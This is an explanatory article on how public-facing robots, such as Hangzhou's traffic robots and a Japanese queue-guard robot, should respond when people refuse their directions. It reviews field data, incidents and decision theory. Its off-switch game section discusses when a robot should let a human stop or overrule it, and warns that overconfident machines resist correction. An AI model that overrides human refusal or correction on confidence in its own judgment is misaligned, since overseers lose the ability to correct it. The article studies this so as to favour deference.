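# How robots should act when people refuse to follow their directions in public

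## Robots that direct people in public

Police in a growing number of Chinese cities post robots at road junctions to direct riders, drivers and pedestrians. One works at the crossing of Tiyuchang Road and Yan'an Road in Hangzhou, in eastern China. During an evening rush hour in 2026, its cameras detected a rider who had stopped past the line. The robot called to "the gentleman in black", asked him to move back behind the line and thanked him for his cooperation. He did so at once, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026).

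When a robot tells a rider to move, the rider may stay where he is. The robot could then repeat the instruction, give a reason, stop asking, call an officer or roll into his path. Its designers have to choose among these responses before deploying it, which is difficult because a camera image seldom shows whether a rider disagreed, misheard or had a good reason to stay.

### The Hangzhou squad

New Atlas' *When a robot cop tells you to stop, do you listen?* describes Hangzhou's first robot, Hangxing No. 1, a pilot model that began working in Binjiang District at the start of December 2025 and could already blow a whistle and give spoken warnings. On 1 May 2026, the first day of the Labour Day holiday, the city's traffic police deployed 15 robots at junctions around the West Lake scenic area, in the lakeside shopping district and on main roads. The robots in the scenic area mostly answer tourists'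 questions. Those at the busy junctions concentrate on riders and pedestrians who break traffic rules, as 徐 reported in *全国首支机器人交警中队,正式上岗* (2026).

The robot is the T2, made by SUPCON Information, a Hangzhou technology firm. It is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and moves on four wheels, with a black police cap and fluorescent vest like those of the city's officers. Its cameras and radar feed onboard recognition software, which looks for people riding e-bikes without a helmet or with passengers, stopping over the line, crossing against the signal or lingering in the traffic lanes. When the software detects a violation, a directional speaker plays a reminder towards the person, identifying them by their clothes. At another junction in September, 骆 and 李 (2026, *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能*) heard robot HJ006 ask a man in grey to move back inside the stop line and a woman in orange to cross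 quickly.

The robot's arms perform eight standard police gestures, including stop, go straight and turn left. The robot synchronises with the traffic signals to within milliseconds, so its gestures should always match the lights. A driver who ignores a gesture is therefore also ignoring the light, whether or not the robot's gestures are legally binding in themselves. Similarly, most of the spoken reminders restate traffic rules that riders must already follow.

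If a rider has not corrected a violation after three reminders, the system records it and sends the record to the traffic police's early-warning centre, where a human decides what happens next, as The Next Web's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* explains. The robot issues no penalties and cannot detain or stop anyone. Police accounts of the rule leave out how long the robot waits between reminders and what the system does about a rider who leaves after the first one.

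Pedestrians can ask the robot for directions by tapping a "Talk to Me" button on its touchscreen, and a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) composes the answer. An upgrade in September added a microphone that filters out street noise, let the robot ask follow-up questions when visitors are vague, and let it turn at its post to cover several sides of the junction. Descriptions of the reminder system don't mention a similar way for riders to respond to a warning, for instance to explain that the bike has broken down on the line.

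### What the figures show

In late June, People's Daily reported that the squad had issued more than 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of service. By August, SUPCON had counted more than 170,000, according to CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report. In mid-September, the traffic police gave 盛 and 李 the latest figures, more than 230,000 warnings and 11,000 services to the public (*更全面了！杭州“钢铁交警”升级，开展交通违法劝导23万余次*, 2026).

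The June figures are inconsistent. Issuing 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours works out to one every 93 seconds, but the same article gives an average of one minute and 43 seconds, which would yield only about 22,600 warnings. The hours are even odder, because 15 robots working the eight to nine hours a day that police describe would pass 647.7 hours in about five days. The total probably covers a short stretch of duty, or counts something narrower than time at the post. The September total implies a slower pace of roughly one warning per robot every five minutes, assuming 15 robots working nine hours a day.

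These numbers don't measure what people did after a warning, and neither the police nor SUPCON appears to have published a compliance rate, meaning the share of people given a direction who then follow it. There is no public count of penalties either. The Next Web noted in August that the traffic bureau had not said how many of the robots' referrals led to a penalty, and the September totals did not include that figure. The police also haven't published how many people reached a third reminder without complying, though they presumably know, because each such case triggers a file.

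The closest thing to a result is SUPCON's claim that the robots helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and stop-line crossing by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify the figure, and the traffic police did not respond to its request for comment. Even if the claim is right, fewer violations would not show that people followed the robots' directions. Some riders may put on a helmet because they see a police cap at the corner, before any robot has addressed them, and others may take another street. Without figures from similar junctions that had no robot, the fall could also reflect the season or a change in ordinary policing.

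SUPCON also says its violation recognition is more than 95% accurate, but nobody has published an independent audit of that figure. If one warning in twenty were mistaken, about 11,500 of the 230,000 warnings in Hangzhou would have gone to people who had done nothing wrong, and who would have had good reason to refuse the robot's directions.

Press accounts of single encounters are no better as evidence, because the person in them always complies. *Smart traffic police robot directs traffic in Jingzhou, C China's Hubei* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes a rider without a helmet who was startled when a robot called out. The rider smiled sheepishly, took a helmet from the bicycle basket and put it on. *“杭警智行”交管机器人亮相全国舞台 用科技的力量守护出行平安* (王, 郑 and 李, 2026) describes a July show in Beijing where a presenter pretended to cross on red. The Hangzhou robot made the stop gesture and asked the presenter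 not to run the light, then gave a thumbs-up when the presenter stepped back. Police and reporters have good reason to choose such scenes, and the accounts leave out any riders who ignored the robot.

### Other cities and other jobs

Hangzhou's deployment is the best documented, but *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通* (赵 and 何, 2026) reports traffic robots at work in more than 20 cities by August. SUPCON alone had nearly 50 robots in about eight cities then and expected to have nearly 200 by the end of the year.

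In January, the robot maker AiMOGA stationed a humanoid on a traffic island in Wuhu, Anhui province. AiMOGA Robotics' *AiMOGA's Intelligent Police Unit R001 Makes Official Debut* (2026) presents it as a partner for officers at the scene. Newsgd's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026) reports that when a cyclist veered into the motor lane, the robot gave a reason with its direction, asking the cyclist to move "for your safety". The robot in Jingzhou, on duty since 3 October, also works beside police.

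Shenzhen went further in March by putting a robot in charge of a busy junction with no officer present, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026). The robot responds to a violation with a sharp whistle, then a corrective gesture. If someone ignores a robot in Wuhu or Jingzhou, an officer can walk over within seconds, but in Longgang any human help has to come from somewhere else.

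Two humanoid robots began work near Shanghai's Expo exhibition centre in July. Baoshan district government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* describes them as auxiliary police officers. The most recent deployment is in Changsha, where a robot that had worked at the APEC events in Shenzhen began a trial on public roads on 18 November (郭, 2026, *智能“新警员”上岗*).

Several police forces plan to give their robots a larger role in enforcement. Shanghai's traffic police want theirs to help officers with enforcement on the spot and to patrol autonomously, according to 上海发布's *新型交管机器人亮相申城，试点赋能道路交通管理* (2026). Shenzhen's authorities intend to use robots in drink-driving checks and to collect evidence of violations. A driver who ignores a robot at a drink-driving check is harder to deal with than a cyclist who ignores one while stopped with a wheel over the line.

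Robots have also begun to direct people in places other than roads. Guarding is the oldest of these jobs. A patrol robot called AnBot started work at Shenzhen airport in 2016. Police in Wuxi now have patrol robots that they plan to send around streets, schools and hospitals (紫牛新闻, *交管机器人、排爆机器狗……无锡公安“智甲战队”登场！*, 2026). At the 36,000-runner Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November, a humanoid called Hangxing No. 2 patrolled between guard posts and helped police manage the flow of pedestrians (Zhang, *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, 2026).

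The Shenzhen company UBTech won a $37 million contract to try out humanoids at crossings on the border with Vietnam, according to Business Recorder's *Humanoid robots to trial guiding crowds at Chinese border crossings* (2025). The planned tasks include guiding lines of passengers and directing vehicles, according to IBTimes UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public*. KIT's *Robots Control Traffic* describes a humanoid that helped children cross a road at a traffic training site in Bratislava while researchers watched how the children responded. Using robots in evacuations remains mostly a research topic, with experiments where robots lead volunteers out of buildings during staged emergencies.

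The reasons to follow a robot's directions vary a good deal across these jobs. A traffic robot can point to a rule and a red light. A robot managing a queue can usually cite only the organiser's wish for an orderly line, and someone who steps out of it may harm nobody. In a fire, following the robot's directions may save a person's life, or may send them the wrong way if the robot's map is out of date.

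### Terms

A direction is any instruction a robot gives a member of the public about where to go or what to do, whether as a request or an order. It can be words, such as "Please reverse back behind the line", or a gesture, such as a raised palm.

Non-compliance means not doing what the robot directed for any reason, including not hearing it or being unable to comply. Refusal is narrower and means noticing and understanding the direction but still not following it. A rider wearing earphones who never hears the reminder is non-compliant, while one who looks at the robot, shakes his head and stays over the line has refused. According to the published descriptions, the Hangzhou rule of three reminders depends on whether the rider has corrected the violation. It therefore applies to non-compliance in general, and a file that reaches the warning centre may concern a rider who never heard the reminders.

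Escalation is any step after a refusal that increases the pressure on the person or the consequences for them, such as speaking louder or threatening a fine. Handover means passing the decision about a refusal to a responsible human. The Hangzhou file is a handover, and arguably also an escalation, because it exposes the rider to a penalty, which a fourth reminder would not have done.

A robot defers when it lets a person's refusal stand. Its deference policy is the set of rules for when it defers, when it persists and when it hands over to a human. Any robot that gives directions has such a policy in practice, even if its designers never called it that. Hangzhou's policy is to remind the person three times and then file a report.

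The term "robot refusal" more often refers to a robot declining a human's command than to a person declining a robot's. Roboticists have studied, for example, whether a robot should obey an order to walk off the edge of a table. That robot's designers can choose its grounds for refusing. When a person refuses a robot's directions at a crossing, the designers may never learn why, and they control only what the robot does next. The owner of a household robot also normally has the right to command it, while a robot's right to direct a passer-by is much less certain.

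### Four responses

When a person refuses a robot's direction, the robot can yield by dropping the direction and letting the person carry on. Where possible, it also adjusts to what they are doing, for instance by holding back other traffic. Yielding respects a person who has information the robot lacks. But it leaves any danger in place, and onlookers may learn that they can ignore the robot too.

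The robot can persist by repeating the direction, rewording it or adding a reason as the Wuhu robot did. This does little harm if the person missed the first reminder. If they heard it, more reminders in front of a crowd may only annoy them.

When a robot hands a refusal over to a person, that person can listen, use discretion and answer for the result. But this takes up human time, which the robots are there to save. According to official data cited by 骆 and 李, the Hangzhou squad reduced the police workload at key junctions by 30 to 50% in peak hours. If one warning in a hundred had led to a file, officers would have had about 2,300 files to read by mid-September.

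Finally, a robot can obstruct a person by putting its body, or something it controls such as a gate, in the way. None of the traffic robots in these accounts does this deliberately, and a 98-kilogram machine that rolled in front of a moving e-bike could cause a crash. In a corridor or doorway, it is harder to tell whether a robot is obstructing someone, because it may block the way just by staying where it is.

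A robot can also combine these responses. The Hangzhou robot persists through three reminders and then hands over, but it never blocks the road, so a rider can leave at any point.

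## What a refusal can mean

A rider who stays over the stop line may not have heard the robot, may have a bike that won't move, or may believe a machine shouldn't order people about. The robot should respond differently in each case, and sometimes it should drop the direction.

Some people who don't follow a robot's direction have missed it, misunderstood it or can't carry it out. Others refuse because they know something the robot doesn't, have a more urgent duty, dispute its right to direct them, want to see what it will do, or are hostile to it.

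### Missing, misreading or being unable to follow a direction

Many people in a busy street don't notice what is happening around them. *Pedestrian smartphone overuse and inattentional blindness* (Chen and Pai, 2018) measured how much pedestrians missed at a signal-controlled crossing in Taipei in 2016 and 2017. A research assistant in a clown costume walked towards people as they crossed, playing Taiwan's national anthem from a phone at about the volume of a conversation. Interviewers then asked 2,556 pedestrians what they had noticed. Of those who had been listening to music, 65.7% had not heard the anthem, compared with 4.2% of those not using a phone. Of those playing Pokémon Go, 45.7% had not seen the clown, compared with 2.9% of those not using a phone. The clown never addressed anyone, so people may be more likely to notice a robot that calls out to "the gentleman in black" through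 a directional speaker.

A robot can't safely assume that a person who avoids it has noticed it. In *Failure to see money on a tree* (Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson, 2014), observers put a signboard on a campus path and questioned walkers who had just passed it. Only 17 of the 27 phone talkers who answered knew that they had passed a signboard, though nobody had walked into it. In a second study, the researchers clipped dollar bills to a branch that hung over a path at head height. Only 12 of 396 people walked into the branch, but only 70 stopped to examine or take the money. The researchers acknowledge that some walkers may have noticed the signboard and forgotten it at once. Even so, a pedestrian who steps round a robot may not know that it gave them a direction.

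Ignoring robots is also ordinary behaviour. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) analysed about 12 hours of video of delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton in England. People rarely paid the robots any attention, even while making room for them. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes a crowded part of Seoul where most pedestrians walked fast and faced forward, often while talking on the phone. There too, people consistently gave way to the delivery robots, which rarely moved aside.

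A person looking at a robot may not be listening to it. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a three-day trial of a talking robot in a British church. Many visitors passed without noticing the robot. Others walked up and stared while it spoke to them, then left without answering. These are field notes without counts, but they suggest that a robot shouldn't treat eye contact as proof that someone has received a direction.

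If a person may not have noticed a direction, the robot should make it easier to notice, for instance by turning towards them or adding a light or a gesture. Louder speech won't help much with someone absorbed in a game, and there is no point in threatening a penalty they won't hear.

People who notice a robot may still not understand what they are meant to do. Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport for *Walking with Robots* (2026). One robot halted in front of a couple and a mother with her child, who all stopped too because they couldn't tell whether it was letting them pass. After a few seconds they walked round it. The robot then set off into the mother's path, and she had to pull the child along to get by. The cleaning robots weren't directing anyone, but a robot that directs people by gesture can cause the same confusion, because someone who sees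 a raised palm may not know whether it is meant for them or for the person behind. The robot should say whom it is addressing and where they should go, in another language if necessary, because repeating the gesture would not clear up the confusion.

Others understand the direction but can't comply. One of the airport robots drove up to a gate as passengers were leaving a plane and got stuck in the crowd behind a luggage trolley, until a cleaning supervisor drove it out. Passengers in a crowd like that could not have backed up even if a robot had told them to. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a pedestrian caught between a delivery robot and a lamppost, who twisted sideways and lifted a bag to avoid touching either. When people are stuck like this, the robot needs to suggest something they can do, direct others out of the way, or move itself. Recording a violation after three reminders would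 penalise them for being stuck.

### Knowing more than the robot, or having something more urgent to do

A rider over the stop line may have seen an officer waving traffic forward, or a child who had fallen behind the bike. The robot may also have made a false detection, wrongly judging that someone was breaking a rule, as a robot did in a queue trial in Kyoto.

In one of the airport videos, three people were waiting at a café when a cleaning robot headed for the gap between the first and second. They stepped apart to let it through, but it stopped, wiggled and eventually went round them. The robot had driven at them as if they were standing there by chance, though anyone could see that they were queueing. People would be right to refuse if a robot with so little understanding told them to disperse.

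When a person who refuses may know more than the robot, the robot should ask for the reason and listen to the answer. It should then drop the direction unless it has independent evidence of danger, in which case it should say what the danger is. A robot that can't understand a spoken reason should at least let the person reach a human who can.

A more urgent duty can justify refusing even a correct direction. San Francisco's emergency services complained that robotaxis had blocked roads during emergencies, according to Linköping University (2024). If a robot tells a paramedic to wait behind a line, the paramedic should keep going, and the robot should move aside and hold back other people if it can.

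Most urgent duties are less dramatic. *In the Wild HRI Scenario* reports a study in which a robot called Tiago approached office workers without warning, and 13 of them did not interact with it. Two had wanted to but had to leave for work. Another worker, who was very busy, asked the researchers whether she had to take part. A robot usually can't check such claims, but believing a false excuse does very little harm if the direction only keeps a queue tidy.

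### The Huntington Park case

In 2019, a fight broke out in the car park at Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles. Cogo Guebara ran to the park's police robot and pushed its emergency alert button. The robot told her to "step out of the way", she said in NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019). She kept pushing, and crouched in front of the camera in case the robot needed to see her face, but nothing happened.

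Rudy Espericuta, who was with her, called 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance crew took away a woman with a bleeding head. Meanwhile, the robot continued along its programmed route, humming a tune and sometimes pausing to ask visitors to "please keep the park clean".

The robot was a K5, an egg-shaped security machine about five feet tall and almost 400 pounds, with "POLICE" on its body. The local police leased it from Knightscope. Police chief Cosme Lozano confirmed that the alert button was not yet connected to the police department and that calls went to Knightscope. The park had no signs explaining this because, Lozano said, the department did not want to falsely advertise the robot. *Incident 77* in the AI Incident Database also records the case.

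Guebara is the source for what the robot said, while the police chief's explanation also supports her report that the button brought no help. It isn't clear why the robot told her to move. It may have played a stock phrase because she was standing in its path. If so, the software treated a person calling for help as an obstacle.

Guebara noticed and understood the direction but refused it because someone was getting hurt. The robot should have stopped and connected her to a person, or told her plainly that it could not. A working button would have helped, but the robot also needed a rule that a request for help overrides any direction to keep its route clear.

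### Objecting, playing and attacking

Some people refuse because they don't accept that a robot may tell them what to do. *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which most people expected service robots to be submissive, and participants said they would rather take a command from a human in the same position. In the paper's own online experiment, 335 people watched a delivery robot try to use a small lift before them. They accepted the robot less when it gave a command or went in first. However, the robot was trying to get the lift for itself, and people may object less to a robot that directs them for public safety.

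Objections can also be about the setting. One visitor to the church happily talked to ChatGPT on the phone but did not want other people to see them using AI in public. Another did not want the robot to start talking because they feared it would disturb the quiet. If someone disputes a robot's right to direct them, the robot should say whose instructions it is passing on and which rule applies, and offer a human to complain to. It should then yield if the direction is only a matter of convenience.

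Other people refuse in order to see what the robot will do. *What Drives You to Interact?* (2025), a two-day study of a conversational robot in a shopping mall, identified four motives for approaching the robot, including curiosity and experimenting with it. *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* mentions young children who deliberately blocked a robot's way, which prompted research on how robots can recognise and avoid such behaviour. A child who blocks a robot to make it say "please move" has a reason to stay as long as the robot keeps saying it. The robot should stop talking, stay still while the child is close and then move off, or ask an accompanying adult for help.

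Hostile people may damage the robot or hurt someone nearby. Police in Mountain View, California, arrested a man in 2017 after he allegedly knocked over a security robot (Reisinger, 2017). In Huntington Park, people tipped over a robot soon after its deployment, and a cyclist later rode into it on purpose. When a robot is under attack, repeating a direction is unlikely to help. The robot should stop, avoid any movement that could injure someone, and call a human.

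However, other behaviour can easily look like hostility. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a window cleaner who stopped work and stepped aside for a delivery robot. The robot slowed down instead of passing, so the cleaner told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick. A system that registered only the kick would classify the cleaner as an attacker, even though the cleaner had first made way for the robot.

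### Refusal as evidence that the direction was wrong

A robot will often be unable to tell why someone has refused. The refusal may still be evidence that the direction was wrong, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives its strength:

P(wrong | refusal) = P(refusal | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(refusal)

Suppose that 10% of a robot's directions are wrong, and that people refuse 75% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. These figures are made up for illustration. Out of 1,000 directions, 100 are wrong and people refuse 75 of them. The other 900 are correct and people refuse 45. Of the 120 refusals, 75 are of wrong directions, so a single refusal raises the probability that the direction was wrong from 10% to about 63%.

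The result changes a great deal if people often refuse correct directions as well:

| Share of correct directions refused | Refusals of wrong directions, per 1,000 directions | Refusals of correct directions, per 1,000 directions | Chance that a refused direction was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 45 | 63% |
| 20% | 75 | 180 | 29% |
| 50% | 75 | 450 | 14% |

If half of people refuse correct directions, a refusal barely moves the estimated chance that a direction is wrong from its starting point of 10%. A refusal is therefore informative only where people usually comply. If people widely ignore a robot, its designers need other ways to find its mistakes, such as having humans review a sample of its directions.

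For a refusal to be a useful sign of error, people must usually comply but also be willing to refuse wrong directions. If they trusted the robot so much that they refused only 10% of its wrong directions and 5% of its correct ones, a refusal would raise the probability of error to just 18%. Whenever the robot made a mistake, most people would go the wrong way, and it would receive few refusals to warn it.

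The effect of a refusal also depends on how likely the robot was to be wrong beforehand. If SUPCON's accuracy claim is right, at most 5% of the Hangzhou robots' detections are wrong. If we start from 5% and keep the other figures in the first example, a refusal would raise the probability of error to 44%. But a direction can be wrong even when the detection is correct, since a rider can be over the line and have nowhere else to go. And without a published compliance rate, outsiders can't work out how much a refusal in Hangzhou should count.

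These calculations assume that the robot can distinguish a refusal from a missed direction. If it can't, a person's failure to move is weaker evidence of error. The Taipei results give a rough idea of how much weaker. Suppose that music listeners miss the robot's direction as often as they missed the anthem, that everyone who misses it stays put, and that the rest behave as in the first example. A music listener's failure to move then raises the probability of error from 10% to only 13%, while the same behaviour from a pedestrian not using a phone raises it to 48%. So a robot that can detect headphones has good reason to give less weight to a lack of movement from people wearing them.

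A robot should not treat repeated refusals by one person as independent. In the first example, counting three ignored reminders as three independent refusals would give a probability of error above 99%, but whatever made the rider ignore the first reminder probably made them ignore the others. Repeating a direction is mainly useful for ruling out that the person missed it. After that, the robot will learn more by asking for a reason than by giving another reminder.

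### The off-switch game

A robot shouldn't insist on a direction just because it is probably right, since a wrong direction may do far more harm than a correct one does good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would let a human switch it off, but the same reasoning applies to a robot deciding whether to let a person's refusal stand.

In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. The robot doesn't know U, only a probability distribution over it. It can act at once, which is worth the average value, E[U]; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or announce the action and wait, giving the human the chance to stop it.

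A human who knows U and chooses rationally will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the average after replacing every loss with zero. Without the human's decision, the robot can expect at most max(E[U], 0). Waiting is always worth at least as much, and strictly more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here, the human's choice is information about whether U is positive.

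A robot directing the public can either insist until the person complies or defer by letting a refusal stand. Suppose following a direction is worth +1 when it is right, which happens 90% of the time, and −5 when it is wrong, perhaps because it sends a rider into the path of a turning lorry. Not following it is worth 0. Insisting is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the person refuses exactly when the direction is wrong, deferring is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the robot does better by deferring even though its directions are usually right.

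This advantage depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain its direction is right expects to gain nothing from a refusal, and if it also expects people to refuse by mistake sometimes, it will calculate that it should overrule them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn that overconfident machines will be hard to correct. They add that underconfident ones will be ineffective. For example, a traffic robot that dropped its directions whenever someone refused would be little use at a junction.

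### When the person is mistaken

People sometimes refuse correct directions and follow wrong ones. They misjudge the speed of a car, or fail to see a vehicle that the robot's radar has detected. With the same payoffs and the refusal rates from the first Bayes example, deferring is worth 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 5 = 0.73, which is below the ideal 0.9 but well above the 0.4 from insisting. Insisting becomes the better choice when people refuse more than about 42% of correct directions. If they refuse half, deferring is worth only about 0.33.

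A robot with these payoffs should defer once the chance of error exceeds one in six. Refusals in the first two rows of the table meet this condition, while those in the last row fall slightly short. Even there, the case for insisting is weak. It would gain only about 0.14 per refusal on average, and the calculation assumes that insisting always works and has no downsides. The gain could easily disappear if some people still refused, or if insisting annoyed people or held up traffic.

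Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, they write, because the car's task is clear and the child can't judge whether the driving is at fault. To model human error more generally, they assume that people make mistakes more often when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

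Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices track the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The robot should defer when the first term is larger. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any pattern of belief and human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

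Later work also found limits to obedience. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can do better than one that follows their literal instructions. To do this, the robot needs a good model of those preferences, which it is unlikely to have for a passer-by it has just encountered. Its designers may know what pedestrians generally want, such as to avoid being hit by traffic, but not why a particular pedestrian is standing still.

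A robot can also reduce the risk of error by checking before it defers. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a simple simulated case in which people make errors 10% of the time and the robot asks for confirmation twice before obeying a command. At a crossing, a robot may have time for only one brief question, such as "Is something stopping you from moving back?"

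### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. But at a junction, the rider may know that the bike's brakes have locked, while the robot knows that the signal is about to change. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that when both sides have private information, the best joint plan sometimes has the robot act without waiting, even if the human is perfectly rational.

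In their example, a person wants an assistant to run code that deletes some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for version 1.0 is worth +3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Code for version 2.0 is worth +5 on 2.0 and −5 on 1.0, where it crashes the system.

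If the assistant always asks, the person does best by approving only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and seeks approval only for the new code. Asking is worthwhile for the new code, which could crash the computer, but it lowers the payoff when the worst outcome is minor. Similarly, a street robot could use its own judgement about repeating a harmless request, but let the person decide whether to follow a direction that could put them in danger.

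Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone. The same holds if one side can tell the other everything it has observed. This is a strong argument for giving riders a way to explain themselves and for having the robot state its reason. But in some of their examples, adding a limited communication channel meant that the best plan involved deferring to the human less often. Giving riders a few buttons to press would therefore not guarantee that the robot deferred more.

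### When other people bear the cost

In the off-switch game, the human who can stop the robot is also the person it is trying to benefit. A robot in public is supposed to benefit everyone at the junction, but the person refusing may be thinking only of themselves. Suppose moving back loses a rider time worth 0.2 but benefits other road users by 1.2. The direction is worth 1 overall, yet a rider who considers only the lost time will refuse it. If every rider refused every direction for this reason, deferring would be worth zero, less than the 0.4 from insisting. The robot would learn from refusals only that moving back was inconvenient, not whether its directions were right.

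The game also has no penalty for waiting. A robot that waits for an answer while someone stands in front of a reversing lorry may get the answer too late. In a slow queue, it can wait a minute without leaving anyone much worse off.

A robot has the strongest reason to defer when the person refusing bears most of the risk and there is time to ask why. An adult riding an e-bike without a helmet mostly risks their own safety, although they may misjudge that risk and the law may require a helmet. A driver who blocks a hospital entrance can delay an ambulance, and has no right to accept that risk on the patient's behalf. The driver may still have a good reason, such as a passenger who has collapsed, so the robot should ask while it calls for help.

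## How often people follow a robot's directions

A refusal is good evidence that a robot has made a mistake only where people usually follow its correct directions. How often people follow a robot's directions varies widely. In one experiment 2 out of 11 people did as the robot asked, and in another all 26 did. Much of the difference seems to come from what the robots asked for and whom they asked, and less from the robots themselves.

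### A queue where almost everyone complied

*Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed field trial, which researchers from Kyoto University and the ATR laboratories ran at a children's event in a Japanese shopping mall from 29 April to 8 May 2022. Their robot, a humanoid on wheels, was 120 centimetres tall and wore a guard's uniform and hat. It managed the queue for a train ride for about 2.6 hours a day and served 2,486 visitors, mostly families with young children.

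The robot mostly ushered visitors into the queue for a train ride. It waited at the end of the queue, pointed newcomers to the next place and then moved back. It succeeded with 2,421 visitors, or 97.4%. That figure is weak evidence of obedience, because people who want a train ride will normally queue anyway. About 10% of visitors didn't join after the first request, apparently because they had stopped to watch the robot out of curiosity. Children often didn't follow its requests until their parents explained them.

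The robot's spoken admonishments of people who appeared to be breaking a rule are a better test. The robot looked for people who left a gap of more than 1.5 metres in front of them and people who stood in the queue area without lining up. A human operator in another room had to confirm each case before the robot could admonish anyone. The operator rejected 39 of the 101 cases as false detections. Without this check, nearly two in five admonishments would have gone to people who were doing nothing wrong. The checking took the operator about 31 minutes in almost 26 hours of service, or 18 seconds per case.

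Once the operator agreed, the robot drove to within 1.2 metres of the person and said, for example, "Could you please move forward?" If they did, it bowed in thanks. If they didn't, it repeated the request. It stopped after three attempts, and event staff stepped in if they saw a need. The Hangzhou robots also stop after three attempts, but they then send a record to the police.

Visitors complied with the robot in 52 of 54 cases (96%), though some did so only after the second or third request. The operator had approved 62 admonishments, but the researchers excluded eight from this count. In five, the visitors had corrected themselves just before the robot spoke. The operator had approved the other three by mistake. In two of these, event staff had already approached the visitors, and the operator had misjudged what the visitors were doing. In the third, the operator saw once the robot was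 close that the visitors had done nothing wrong, and called off any further admonishment.

In the two failures, visitors ignored the robot's repeated admonishments until staff intervened. In one, a mother and her two children were queueing in a disorganised way. The robot asked them to line up along the chain, but they sat down on the ground near the end of the queue. It asked twice more. The mother seemed to have heard but went on talking to her children, and the robot stopped asking. A staff member who had been watching then walked over. As she approached, the mother finished what she was doing and joined the queue with her children. The mother may have been refusing, or she may have needed another minute.

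The true rate of non-compliance is uncertain because there were only two failures in 54 cases. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 13%. This interval accounts only for chance variation among similar visitors at a similar event. It also assumes the 54 cases are independent, although people in a queue watch what happens to one another.

Edirisinghe and colleagues interviewed 87 visitors, but the robot had admonished only six of them. All six had complied, and four said they had realised their mistake when the robot pointed it out. Of 73 visitors the robot had not admonished, 66 said they would obey it. Forty-three thought an admonishment would be easier to accept from a robot than from a person, often because a robot has no emotions. One mother said she would comply to set her children an example, but that the admonishment would annoy her if she were single. The researchers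 didn't interview anyone who had ignored the robot, and they acknowledge that people who liked it may have been more willing to talk.

The trial can't show how visitors respond when a robot is wrong, because the operator removed most of the false detections. Suppose the robot had acted on all 101 detections, and people had refused three-quarters of the mistaken admonishments, the rate used in the earlier Bayes example. About 29 of roughly 31 refusals would then have come from people who had done nothing wrong. In a setting like this, a robot without a human check should treat almost every refusal as a sign that it made a mistake.

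### Shoppers with phones

Robots had far less success when they asked shoppers to stop using their phones while walking. In *Stop Ignoring Me!* (Schneider, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a robot approached 160 phone users in a shopping mall over four days, and about half ignored it. The 95% interval for that share is roughly 42% to 58%, so chance can't explain the difference between the mall and queue results.

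The researchers interviewed 19 of the walkers and interpreted their answers using cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs and try to reduce the discomfort. A walker who accepts that using a phone while walking is wrong could put it away, but it is easier to keep scrolling and decide that the matter is unimportant or that a robot's warning doesn't count. Schneider and colleagues call this trivialization, and found that people who ignored the robot justified themselves this way. Edirisinghe and colleagues attribute trivialization to the immaturity of the technology, which makes the robot easy to dismiss.

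Schneider and colleagues then developed a strategy in which the robot anticipates the excuse, making it harder for the walker to use. In a second round with 167 walkers, significantly fewer people ignored the robot when it used this strategy, though Edirisinghe and colleagues point out that a noticeable share still ignored it.

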